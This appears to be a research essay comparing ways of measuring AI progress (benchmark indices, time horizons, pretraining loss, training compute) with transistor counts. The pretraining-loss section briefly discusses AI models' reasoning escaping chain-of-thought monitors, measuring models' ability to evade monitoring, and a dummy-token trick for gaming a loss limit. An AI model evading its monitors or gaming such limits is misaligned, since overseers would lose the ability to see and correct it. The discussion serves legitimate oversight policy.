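| 80 to 90 percent | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 89 to 99 percent | 12.5 | 8.8 |

The curves disagree mainly near the ceiling. In an index that covers dozens of benchmarks, each model scores in the middle of the range on some of them, so the choice of curve probably shifts individual models slightly and doesn't change the broad trend.

The choice of benchmarks matters more. Designers want to distinguish between the best current models, so they choose tasks those models can almost do. Suppose the leading models climb from 20 to 80 percent on one benchmark in a year, then do the same on its replacement the next year. The capability gain this implies depends on each benchmark's slope, which is how steeply scores rise with capability. If both slopes are 0.2, capability rose by 14 points each year. If the replacement's slope is 0.4, capability rose by only 7 points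 in the second year, so progress halved. To find the slope, Epoch needs models with middling scores on both benchmarks, but most old models score near zero on a replacement hard enough for new ones. The formula can still produce an answer because it assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shape. If that is wrong, a change in the benchmarks could be mistaken for a change in the models.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

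This objection applies directly to the question of whether AI progress has accelerated, because the answer depends on the size of steps. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The study fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to an early cut-off date and tested how well each one forecast the following six months. It then moved the cut-off forward and repeated the test.

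For the first three measures, the best forecasts came from one straight line for reasoning models and another for older kinds of model. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML. It suggests this may be because WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers had not been training for such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

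The agreement among the three measures is weaker confirmation than it seems, because they are not independent. All three use a logistic curve and consist largely of programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Benchmark developers were also turning to long chains of reasoning around the time models learned to produce them. For METR's measure, the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found is another possible cause, since the best models passed through it in the years after GPT-4.

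But part of the finding depends only on the order of the models. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released in December 2024, has an ECI of 142.7. GPT-4.5, which came out two months later and lacks that kind of reasoning, has 137.6. Stretching or compressing the scale can't reverse that order, so reasoning models did pull ahead on these benchmarks. The ratio between 14 points a year and 6 is less certain, because it assumes that a point near 150 represents as much progress as a point near 130.

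Companies have begun to attach consequences to such ratios. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI is dramatically accelerating progress. One condition is that capabilities advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). METR studied Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and estimated that progress was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The evidence included a doubled rate of improvement on the ECI (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

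On the exponential relabelling above, a steady 14 points a year would become yearly gains that are each 2.6 times the last. The same models would then have met a "twice as fast" condition within nine months, with no change in the ECI trend. Anthropic can reasonably fix one scale and compare rates on it, but the result would still depend on that scale, and METR's wide range doesn't include the uncertainty over which scale to use.

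### Horizons and real work

A unit that is hard to interpret could still be useful if it predicted what models do in practice. METR's original tasks were cleaner than most engineering work, and its researchers rated each one for messiness, meaning features that make real projects harder than self-contained exercises. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that in the original results no model succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half of the tasks. Those models are now old, but the difference between the tasks and real work remains.

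In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared extrapolated horizons with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. He converted each model's ECI into a METR horizon at 80 percent success. The converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For AI 2027, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, the ratios were 111 and 114.

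A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. If the ratio stayed constant, forecasters could correct for it by adding 20 months to the graph's dates. Naam found that the gap was growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If so, the graph gives the wrong growth rate for real work as well as the wrong level.

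Some of the gap may come from Naam's conversion. He compares real work with horizons inferred from the ECI, not with METR's measurements, and 80 percent horizons depend heavily on the slope of the fitted curve. A single horizon also averages over different kinds of work, so it depends on which tasks are in the set. A model might, for example, be good at watching over a training run but poor at writing the code that serves models to users.

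### The price of a fixed score

Cost per component was the price of one unchanging thing, and the closest equivalent in AI is the price of a fixed level of performance. GPT-4 has an ECI of 126.2, and GPT-4o mini, a much smaller model that OpenAI released 16 months later, has 126.9. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 at launch, and 15 cents and 60 cents for GPT-4o mini. The price of about the same score therefore fell 200-fold for input and 100-fold for output, halving every two to two and a half months. On Flamm's assumptions, the cost of a component halved every three years.

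The price of a given level of performance avoids most of the objection to the ECI. The comparison requires only that the newer model be at least as good as the older one. Benchmarks can show this even if a point doesn't represent the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale, so relabelling the scale without changing the order of scores doesn't affect the result. Dollars have a true zero and can be added, so it is meaningful to say that a price has halved.

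However, the rate of decline depends strongly on the benchmark and score chosen. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that prices for matching particular scores had fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Chip buyers did not face such a spread, because a transistor was much the same product on every chip. A small model trained on material that resembles a famous benchmark may also match GPT-4's score on it without matching GPT-4 on other tasks.

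Price per token can also mislead, because a reasoning model may use many times more tokens than another model on the same question. The total price of completing the benchmark is a better measure, though it includes the seller's chosen profit or subsidy, as the price of a TSMC wafer does.

The biggest limitation of tracking the price of a fixed score is that a score has no price until some model reaches it. Nobody could buy GPT-5's score in 2023 at any price. The measure shows how quickly existing abilities get cheaper, but not when new ones will arrive.

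### The five properties

Outsiders with a microscope can still recount the transistors on an 8086. They can also run many AI benchmarks themselves, but they can't always recheck old results. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models METR had measured, partly because some were no longer publicly available and others needed extensive changes to the software around them.

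None of the performance measures adds up from a true zero the way transistor counts do, though prices can be added. Two models that score 75 on the ECI don't make one that scores 150, and running a model with a one-hour horizon twice doesn't give it a two-hour horizon.

Developers can raise benchmark scores quickly where software can check the answers, but much less reliably where success depends on judgement. Scores and time horizons are also only loosely linked to cost and performance, as the gap between Naam's extrapolated horizons and the companies' internal ones suggests, though the price of reaching a fixed score measures cost directly.

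These measures are least useful for shared planning over long periods. The chip roadmaps looked fifteen years ahead, while a benchmark may saturate in one to three years. Epoch's interval for the next record on the ECI is already almost ten points wide, or about eight months of progress. A forecast for 2035 would have to assume that a point on the index will mean the same thing on benchmarks that nobody has written yet.

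## Is a model's prediction error a better unit?

Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, measured before reinforcement learning. It avoids one weakness of benchmarks, because a model can keep getting slightly better at predicting the same text long after it would have reached the maximum score on a fixed set of tasks. Losses can also be added, unlike points on an index, because they measure the length of the text when it is encoded using the model's predictions. OpenAI and Anthropic both published their pretraining losses in late 2026, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies set shared limits on pretraining loss. But the measure leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds, and each company calculates it on its own private data.

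### Prediction as compression

A language model reads text as tokens, and at each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One looks up the probability that the model gave to "chocolate" after reading "I really like", takes its natural logarithm and reverses the sign. Doing this for all n tokens of a test text and averaging gives the cross-entropy loss:

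loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token, given everything before it)

A model's loss on a token is zero if it was certain of the right token, and 4.6 if it gave that token a 1 percent chance. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 3 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. OpenAI's chart shows "log-perplexity", which is the loss.

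Losses add up because the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and logarithms turn products into sums. The sum also has a physical meaning, the space needed to store the text. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that anyone who has the probabilities can store a text in about −log₂(probability) bits. If two people have the same model, one can send the other a file by transmitting just enough bits to pick out each token from the model's predictions. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token with a probability of one eighth takes three. Dividing a loss by ln 2, or 0.693, converts it to bits per token. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) starts from this equivalence and describes pretraining as "training a compressor".

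overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the levels that OpenAI gave: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. The table converts these losses to other units. The third column is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the right tokens.

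| Loss | Perplexity | Probability of the right token | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37 percent | 1.43 |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40 percent | 1.31 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47 percent | 1.10 |
| 0.70 | 2.01 | 50 percent | 1.01 |
| 0.68 | 1.97 | 51 percent | 0.98 |

The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 nats saves a third of a bit per token. A file of a million tokens would shrink from about 1.43 million bits to 1.10 million, or by 23 percent.

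The total code length of a text behaves like a transistor count, because the bits for two files add up to the bits for both. Loss per token is an average, so it behaves like transistor density, which does not add. Both measures of prediction error have a true zero, but no model can reach it because text contains choices that nobody could predict, such as the name a programmer picks for a variable. Nobody knows how much of the remaining loss comes from these choices.

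Any estimate of the rate of progress depends on this unknown floor. If the floor is zero, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 removed 23 percent of the avoidable loss. If it is 0.5, the same fall removed 47 percent, and if it is 0.7, 79 percent. Loss therefore gives meaningful ratios of file length, but not of the distance left to perfect prediction, which has no agreed zero.

### The curve that OpenAI published

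Pachocki's post of 22 November 2026 covered 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onward. OpenAI tested all of them on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the company has tracked the measure privately since at least 2019.

Pretraining loss has not followed a steady line like the one Moore drew. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight segments to the loss curve for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Most of the earlier fall came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had nearly the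 same loss, and that the rapid improvement began with GPT-5.3.

The forum commenter gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem it could apply two years of accumulated research at once, with computing power to spare. If so, the recent slope partly reflects catching up and will not last. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend is an artefact, because OpenAI tests on code and has trained its recent models on more of it. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI concedes that its sample of held-out code is small.

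Starting from 0.76, a model would reach 0.70 in about five months at the recent rate and in nearly three years at the old one. Pachocki leans towards the faster forecast and thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining itself is conceivable as soon as 2027.

Pachocki proposes that companies adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and that no company cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a particular milestone. The idea grew out of an earlier essay, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), which argued that confidence in safety has to constrain the scaling of AI. OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out before they answer. The September essay warned that this method is becoming less reliable, partly because better pretraining makes models much smarter "even without using verbalized reasoning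 at all".

That is a good reason to watch loss in particular. A model must give its probabilities for the next token without first writing out any reasoning, so loss tracks the kind of ability that leaves monitors the least to read. This also makes loss weaker as a general measure of progress, because, as OpenAI acknowledges, writing out its reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity.

### Anthropic's reply

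Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December with the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. The curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. Loss and ability improved together in the November model. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that it had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, on Anthropic's internal capability index.

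Kaplan's main objection is that they often don't. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures. The Claude models' losses come from Anthropic's own test and are not on OpenAI's scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three | 130 |
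| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three | 140 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though their losses differed by only 0.002. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A rule blocking models with a loss below a limit between those two, for example 0.89, would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. The index is Anthropic's own, but o1 and GPT-4.5 each score within a point of their figures here on Epoch AI's public index, so Anthropic's scoring method is unlikely to explain the result.

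The other two drawbacks concern what companies would do under a limit. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports Kaplan's point that a developer could change its training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost. For example, a company could train its model to reserve a tenth of its probability for a dummy token that never occurs in real text. Every correct token would then get 0.9 times its former probability, and the loss would rise by −ln 0.9, or 0.105, which is more than it fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. One line of code that ignores the dummy token would restore the original predictions. An inspector would catch this trick but might miss subtler ones.

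Kaplan also expects that if companies limit only pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks with automatic scoring, and it has evidence that flawed tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

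How much progress would such a limit leave? Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this from 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Their weights, the internal numbers that make up a model, are public, so Ivanov could measure the loss of each underlying pretrained model. The analysis then predicted each finished model's ECI from that loss and the release date:

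ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

The constant c, the yearly gain among models with equal loss, is estimated at 6.9 points (95 percent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models gained 13.3 points a year in total. So about 52 percent of the progress (35 to 75 percent) would have happened even if pretrained models had stopped improving. Ivanov concludes that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

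The estimate could be too low or too high for the leading companies. If pretraining were off limits, they would move staff and computing power into reinforcement learning, and progress at a fixed loss would then be faster than in Ivanov's data. But makers of open models can train on the answers of stronger closed models, and the gains from doing so might disappear if everyone observed the cap.

### Comparing one company's loss with another's

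Companies split text into tokens in different ways, and a model that cuts text into smaller pieces gets a lower loss per token without predicting any better. Taylor and McCoy measured the effect on WikiText-2, a standard sample of Wikipedia articles. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B split the sample into 328,704 tokens, 13.8 percent more than Meta's Llama 3 did.

Their correction uses the fact that total loss is a code length. They multiply a model's loss per token by its number of tokens n, which gives the total for the text, and then divide by the number m that a reference model needs. In terms of perplexity, the result is:

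normalised perplexity = perplexity^(n/m)

| Model | Tokens | Perplexity | Normalised to Llama 3's tokens | Total code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 328,704 | 4.10 | 4.99 | 670,000 bits |
| Google's Gemma 3 27B | 294,912 | 4.74 | 4.90 | 662,000 bits |

On the raw figures Mixtral looks clearly better. In fact Gemma compresses the sample into slightly fewer bits, so the correction reverses their order.

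The same issue may affect OpenAI's own curve. Mowshowitz relays a concern that the curve doesn't correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer produced 3 percent fewer tokens for the same code, a model that predicted exactly as well as GPT-4 would show a loss of 0.938 instead of 0.91. That increase would be more than four times the improvement that the chart shows between the two models. OpenAI could settle this by publishing total bits for the whole test sample.

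Normalisation can't fix differences between test texts. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, and some code is easier to predict. If half of one company's code were standard passages that any model predicts almost perfectly, its loss would be about half that of a company without them. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's view that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. That is right if "shape" means the date of a bend or the proportion by which the slope steepened. The slopes are not comparable, because the easy passages would halve the yearly fall in loss as well as the loss itself.

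Testing every model on the same text would solve this. Ivanov used web pages, code and other documents that appeared after all 19 models had finished training, so none could have memorised them. Losses on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, and the main result hardly depended on which one Ivanov used. This is some evidence against Ord's worry about code, though it comes from different models. A closed company would have to run its own pretrained models on the shared text or let someone else do it. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan raised the idea of placing evaluators inside the companies.

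Published text would end up in later training data, so the testers would have to replace it regularly. This would do less harm than replacing a benchmark, because companies that keep their old models can run them all on the new text without experts to write questions or grade answers. The whole series would then be measured in the same unit.

### Which abilities come at which loss?

Mowshowitz quotes a more basic objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, that nobody on Earth had predicted "which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis". OpenAI linked a loss of 0.76 to mathematical discoveries after they had happened. Its claim about 0.70 to 0.68 is a forecast, but it predicts "further transformative capabilities", which is so broad that almost any impressive result would count.

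The link is hard to predict because a large improvement on a few tokens can barely change the average loss. Suppose that one token in every thousand depends on seeing the next step of a mathematical argument, and that the probability a model gives to the right token rises from 1 percent to 90 percent. Its loss on that token falls by 4.5, but its average loss falls by only 0.0045, less than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Getting slightly better at guessing where programmers put line breaks could lower the average by the same amount. Du (2024) makes the related point that a model's probability of giving a particular correct answer is e^(−loss on that answer), and the average loss over all text doesn't determine the loss on any one answer.

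No one could predict from transistor counts which products would appear, either. But Moore's forecast was precise about cost, and Dennard's rules gave the speed and power of the next generation before anyone built it. There are no such rules for loss. Lorica observes that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, but companies were also improving their reinforcement learning over the same period. The models that produced the mathematical results had both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so loss alone can't account for those results. Reasoning models also arrived during the flat stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, which supports this caution.

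### A target and a limit

In the chip industry's roadmap, competitors agreed on a transistor density to reach. Pachocki also wants competitors to agree on a number, but as a limit. Companies would promise not to let a model's loss go below it without better monitoring.

When one tool came late, chipmakers could reach the roadmap's target with another. With a limit on loss, that kind of substitution would be a loophole, because a company that can't lower its loss can use reinforcement learning to reach the same abilities, as OpenAI did with o3.

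The incentives to cheat differ as well. A chipmaker that exaggerated its transistor count still had to sell the chip, and its customers would notice if it was slow. Customers don't choose a model by its loss, so a company that made its loss look worse would lose no sales. Outside checks are therefore more necessary when loss is used as a limit than when it is used as a target. Pachocki's September essay proposed that auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforce safety standards, but according to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's November essays name no outside verifier.

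Competition helped the roadmap because companies tried to beat its dates. But under an agreed limit, a company that gets ahead has broken the agreement, and one that stops loses ground to competitors. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that pausing their top models' training and evaluation in September came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI".

Setting a limit also requires knowing which loss is dangerous, and Yudkowsky says nobody has been able to predict that. The roadmap's experts were setting targets, so they had to work out what factories could achieve by a given year, which they did well for memory cells. One can set a limit cautiously, at a high loss where models are less capable, but then it restricts companies earlier and they will be more tempted to go around it.

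These are arguments against relying on loss alone, which Pachocki never proposed. Kaplan suggests adding measures of a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. But each of these measures has a less definite unit than bits.

### How loss scores on the five properties

Outsiders can check loss only for models with public weights. Ivanov measured it without help from the makers, and left out one large model only because it didn't fit on the machine. Customers of a closed model never get access to the pretrained version, so they have to rely on the loss the company reports.

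Loss comes closest to transistor count in additivity of all the performance measures. It can be expressed as a code length, and code lengths add up, have a true zero and can be compared between 2022 and 2026 if the text is the same. But they have no known relation to ability.

Developers know how to lower loss by training larger models on more and better data, but OpenAI's almost flat curve from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 shows that they either can't or don't choose to do so on a regular schedule. Loss also helps predict how strong a model will be if the later training stays the same, though it doesn't measure price. It stopped predicting the strength of the finished product when reinforcement learning became a second way to improve models, much as transistor count stopped predicting speed once voltages could no longer fall.

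Companies could plan jointly around loss for a narrow purpose, such as slowing one source of progress, while evaluators inside each company check the figure on a common text. Loss is a poor basis for a fifteen-year schedule because its rate of decline changed sevenfold within months. A planner in 2025 who had extended the old trend would have expected a loss of 0.76 sometime in the 2030s.

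## Can computing power be counted as transistors were?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, each an addition or multiplication of two numbers, that developers use to train a model. It is counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It measures what goes into a model, and its unit resembles the transistor more closely than a benchmark point does. But people disagree about which operations to include, and the companies with the strongest models mostly keep their totals private.

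### Two ways to count

The first way starts from the model and its data. A parameter is one of the internal numbers that training adjusts. When a model processes a token, it multiplies roughly every parameter by another number and adds the result to a total, which takes two operations per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much. That makes six operations per parameter for every token:

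training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The second way starts from the machines:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the speed a chip achieves as a share of its peak speed. It is typically 30 to 50 percent in large training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion (10^11) parameters on 10 trillion (10^13) tokens. The first formula gives 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer uses 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, about that of Nvidia's H100, and runs them at 40 percent utilisation. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so the run takes 1.5 million seconds, or about 17 days. Someone who knew only the chips and the time would have to guess the utilisation, and guesses from 30 to 50 percent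 would give totals from 4.5 to 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

The factor of six is also approximate, and *Hugging Carbon* (2026) puts it between 5 and 8. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow companies to use either method if the result is accurate to within 30 percent. The total has legal consequences because the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk and places extra duties on its developer.

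For a real model the two methods can disagree by much more than 30 percent. The European Commission estimates the compute for an unnamed "Model H", which has one billion parameters and took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. At an assumed 50 percent utilisation, that comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The details match Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, for which *UberWeb* (2026) uses the parameter formula and gets 5.4 × 10^22, a twelfth as much. Lower utilisation is unlikely to explain the gap, which would still be sevenfold at 30 percent. A likelier cause is that Meta trained this small model partly to imitate larger ones, and running the larger ones takes chip time that the formula leaves out.

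### Which operations belong in the total?

Number formats cause a fairly small error. Chips can store each number in 16 bits or in 8, which is less precise but faster to process. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends counting all operations equally whatever their format, and the Commission and Epoch AI do the same. Nvidia's H800 chip performs at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 15.13 × 10^14 on 8-bit ones. A company could therefore record 53 percent more compute by using 8 bits instead of 16 on the same chips for the same time. An outsider who guessed the wrong format would make an error of the same size, about as large as the gap between the two transistor counts for Intel's 8086.

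Experiments and failed runs make a much bigger difference. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs of released models took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and 22.6 and 12.3 percent at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. If the 17-day run above were a tenth of its project, the whole project would have used 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and counting all of it would move the model from below the EU threshold to well above it. The true multiple is probably less than ten, because the estimates are shares of spending, and experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

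Most official rules leave the experiments out. The European Commission excludes computing that helps a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", and the Frontier Model Forum excludes discarded versions. Chips are counted in a similar way, since nobody adds the transistors on Intel's prototypes to the count for the finished product. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) instead says developers should count everything a project uses except pre-existing open resources and work done only to reduce risks to society. Both rules are reasonable, because the final run is the better figure for comparing finished models, while the project total is closer to the computing it took to find out how to build one.

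Synthetic data, which is text that a model generates for training, makes computing power harder to count. The European Commission counts the computing that produced it, including samples that the developer threw away. Generating a token takes one forward pass, or about two operations per parameter. If a model of the same size generates the data and the developer keeps one sample in ten, each token kept takes 20 operations per parameter to generate and only 6 to train on. But if the developer publishes the data, the rules exclude the computing used to generate it, so the same model would have a much lower count.

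The rules also exclude the computing power used to train the parent model in distillation, where a developer trains one model to imitate another. A small model can therefore learn much of what its parent learned in a large training run and still have a low total.

Reinforcement learning complicates the count because the model has to generate many attempts at each task to learn from, which leaves chips idle more often than pretraining does. If utilisation were a third of the pretraining level, a company that spent half its chip time on reinforcement learning would record only a quarter of its operations there. The share going to stages after pretraining has been growing. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU, cites an estimate of about 20 percent for DeepSeek-R1, an early Chinese reasoning model.

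Training compute also omits the operations a model performs when it answers. A reasoning model can often do better by writing out more steps, which takes more computing after training. OpenAI divided its computing in 2025 about evenly between research and serving its models, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A chip's peak speed is a poor guide to how much serving it can do, which also depends on memory and communication between chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing power of the chips grew 2.6-fold.

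### Totals that companies keep private

Transistors can be counted on a finished chip, but the number of operations used to train a model can't be determined from the finished model, so it has to come from the developer or from an estimate. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of 62 AI systems, found compute estimates for all 35 with public weights but for only 8 of the 27 closed ones.

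Where a company discloses too little, Epoch AI estimates training compute from news reports about its chips and training time. For some closed models, it infers compute from benchmark scores by fitting a curve to models whose compute is public and finding the compute that corresponds to the closed model's scores. Because these estimates assume a relationship between compute and scores, they cannot serve as evidence that compute improves scores, and Epoch AI advises researchers to exclude them from that kind of analysis.

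Epoch AI labels each estimate by its margin of error at 90 percent confidence. The last column converts that margin into months of growth at the recent rate for leading models, which is a doubling every 5.2 months.

| Epoch AI's label | Possible error, either way | Months of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 8 |
| Likely | 10 times | 17 |
| Speculative | 31 times | 26 |

GPT-4 is in the last group because its estimate rests on second-hand reports. These errors are far larger than any dispute about transistors, but they affect the trend less than one might expect because leading models' compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. If the newest estimate were off by a factor of three, the doubling time would be 4.6 or 5.9 months instead of 5.2.

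### Parameters, the literal counterpart of components

The number of parameters in a model is the most literal counterpart to the number of components on a chip. Parameters are discrete parts of the finished product, and anyone with the model file can count them. Their number can also be calculated from a published design. Epoch AI added up the parameters in each layer of the original transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, and got 210 million, compared with the 213 million its designers reported.

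But a bigger model is not reliably better, partly because developers can train models of the same size on very different amounts of text. The table uses figures from *UberWeb* and, for the two unnamed models, from the European Commission.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DatologyAI 3B | 3 | 1 | 1.8 × 10^22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | 9 | 1.6 × 10^23 |
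| Granite 4.0 micro | 3 | 15 | 2.7 × 10^23 |
| Model A | 3.8 | 3.3 | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| Model C | 0.6 | 36 | 1.3 × 10^23 |

The three models with 3 billion parameters differ 15-fold in compute. Model C has less than a sixth of Model A's parameters but took more compute to train. The European Commission based its thresholds on compute rather than size because compute reflects both parameters and data in one number.

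Parameter count is also no longer a single number, because a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token and so has both a total count and a smaller active count. The formula for compute uses the active count, but a company can quote the total to impress buyers. Better training methods and data have further weakened the link between parameter count and capability, which is how GPT-4o mini could match GPT-4's capability index despite being much smaller. Scaling up does not guarantee a better model either. xAI's Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

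Parameter count stopped tracking model quality much sooner than transistor count stopped tracking speed, and outsiders usually can't find out how many parameters a closed model has.

### How fast compute is growing

OpenAI reported in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a rise of more than 300,000-fold. Its counting rules, which the research project AI Impacts reproduces, already treated every number format alike. Growth has since slowed. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run Epoch AI has estimated is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Data on closed models has been sparse since early 2025, so the recent part of the trend is less certain.

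Developers can raise compute by using more chips, faster chips or longer runs. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found total growth of about 4.2-fold a year and estimated how much each of these contributed.

| Source of growth | Yearly factor |
|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 |
| Longer training | 1.53 |
| Faster chips | 1.41 |

The factors multiply to 3.6, slightly less than the total, because the records for each are incomplete. Only the last factor is progress in technology of the kind Moore described. Chip performance per dollar has doubled about every 1.7 years since 2023, close to Moore's two-year rate. But AI developers raise compute mainly by paying for more of it, and the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year. Chipmakers, by contrast, raised the number of transistors mainly by making each one smaller and cheaper.

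Training runs are nearing a limit on their length. Epoch AI expects the leading runs to reach about nine months around 2027, and judges anything longer uneconomic. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from 4.2-fold to about 2.7-fold a year unless developers added chips faster.

The supply of chips is growing more slowly than training runs. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, down from about sixfold a year in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, though they may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Training runs can outgrow the supply only while leading companies take a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) illustrates this with two companies that start with 20 percent of the world's AI computing power and quadruple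 theirs every year while the world's total triples. Within five years they would use about 80 percent of the total.

### Do companies plan around it?

AI companies do plan their computing power in advance, but mostly in gigawatts of electrical power and through private contracts. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centre capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and its internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits. In April 2026 alone, Anthropic signed multi-gigawatt agreements with Amazon and Google. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028, more than twice that of today's largest site. A power company can build to a target in gigawatts without knowing anything about AI, much as a lithography supplier could work to a line width without designing chips.

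Computing power is also easy to redirect. Anthropic agreed to pay xAI, a direct competitor, up to $15 billion a year to rent all of one data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second. A company that builds too much can rent out the surplus, so committing early is less risky than it was for the chip industry's suppliers.

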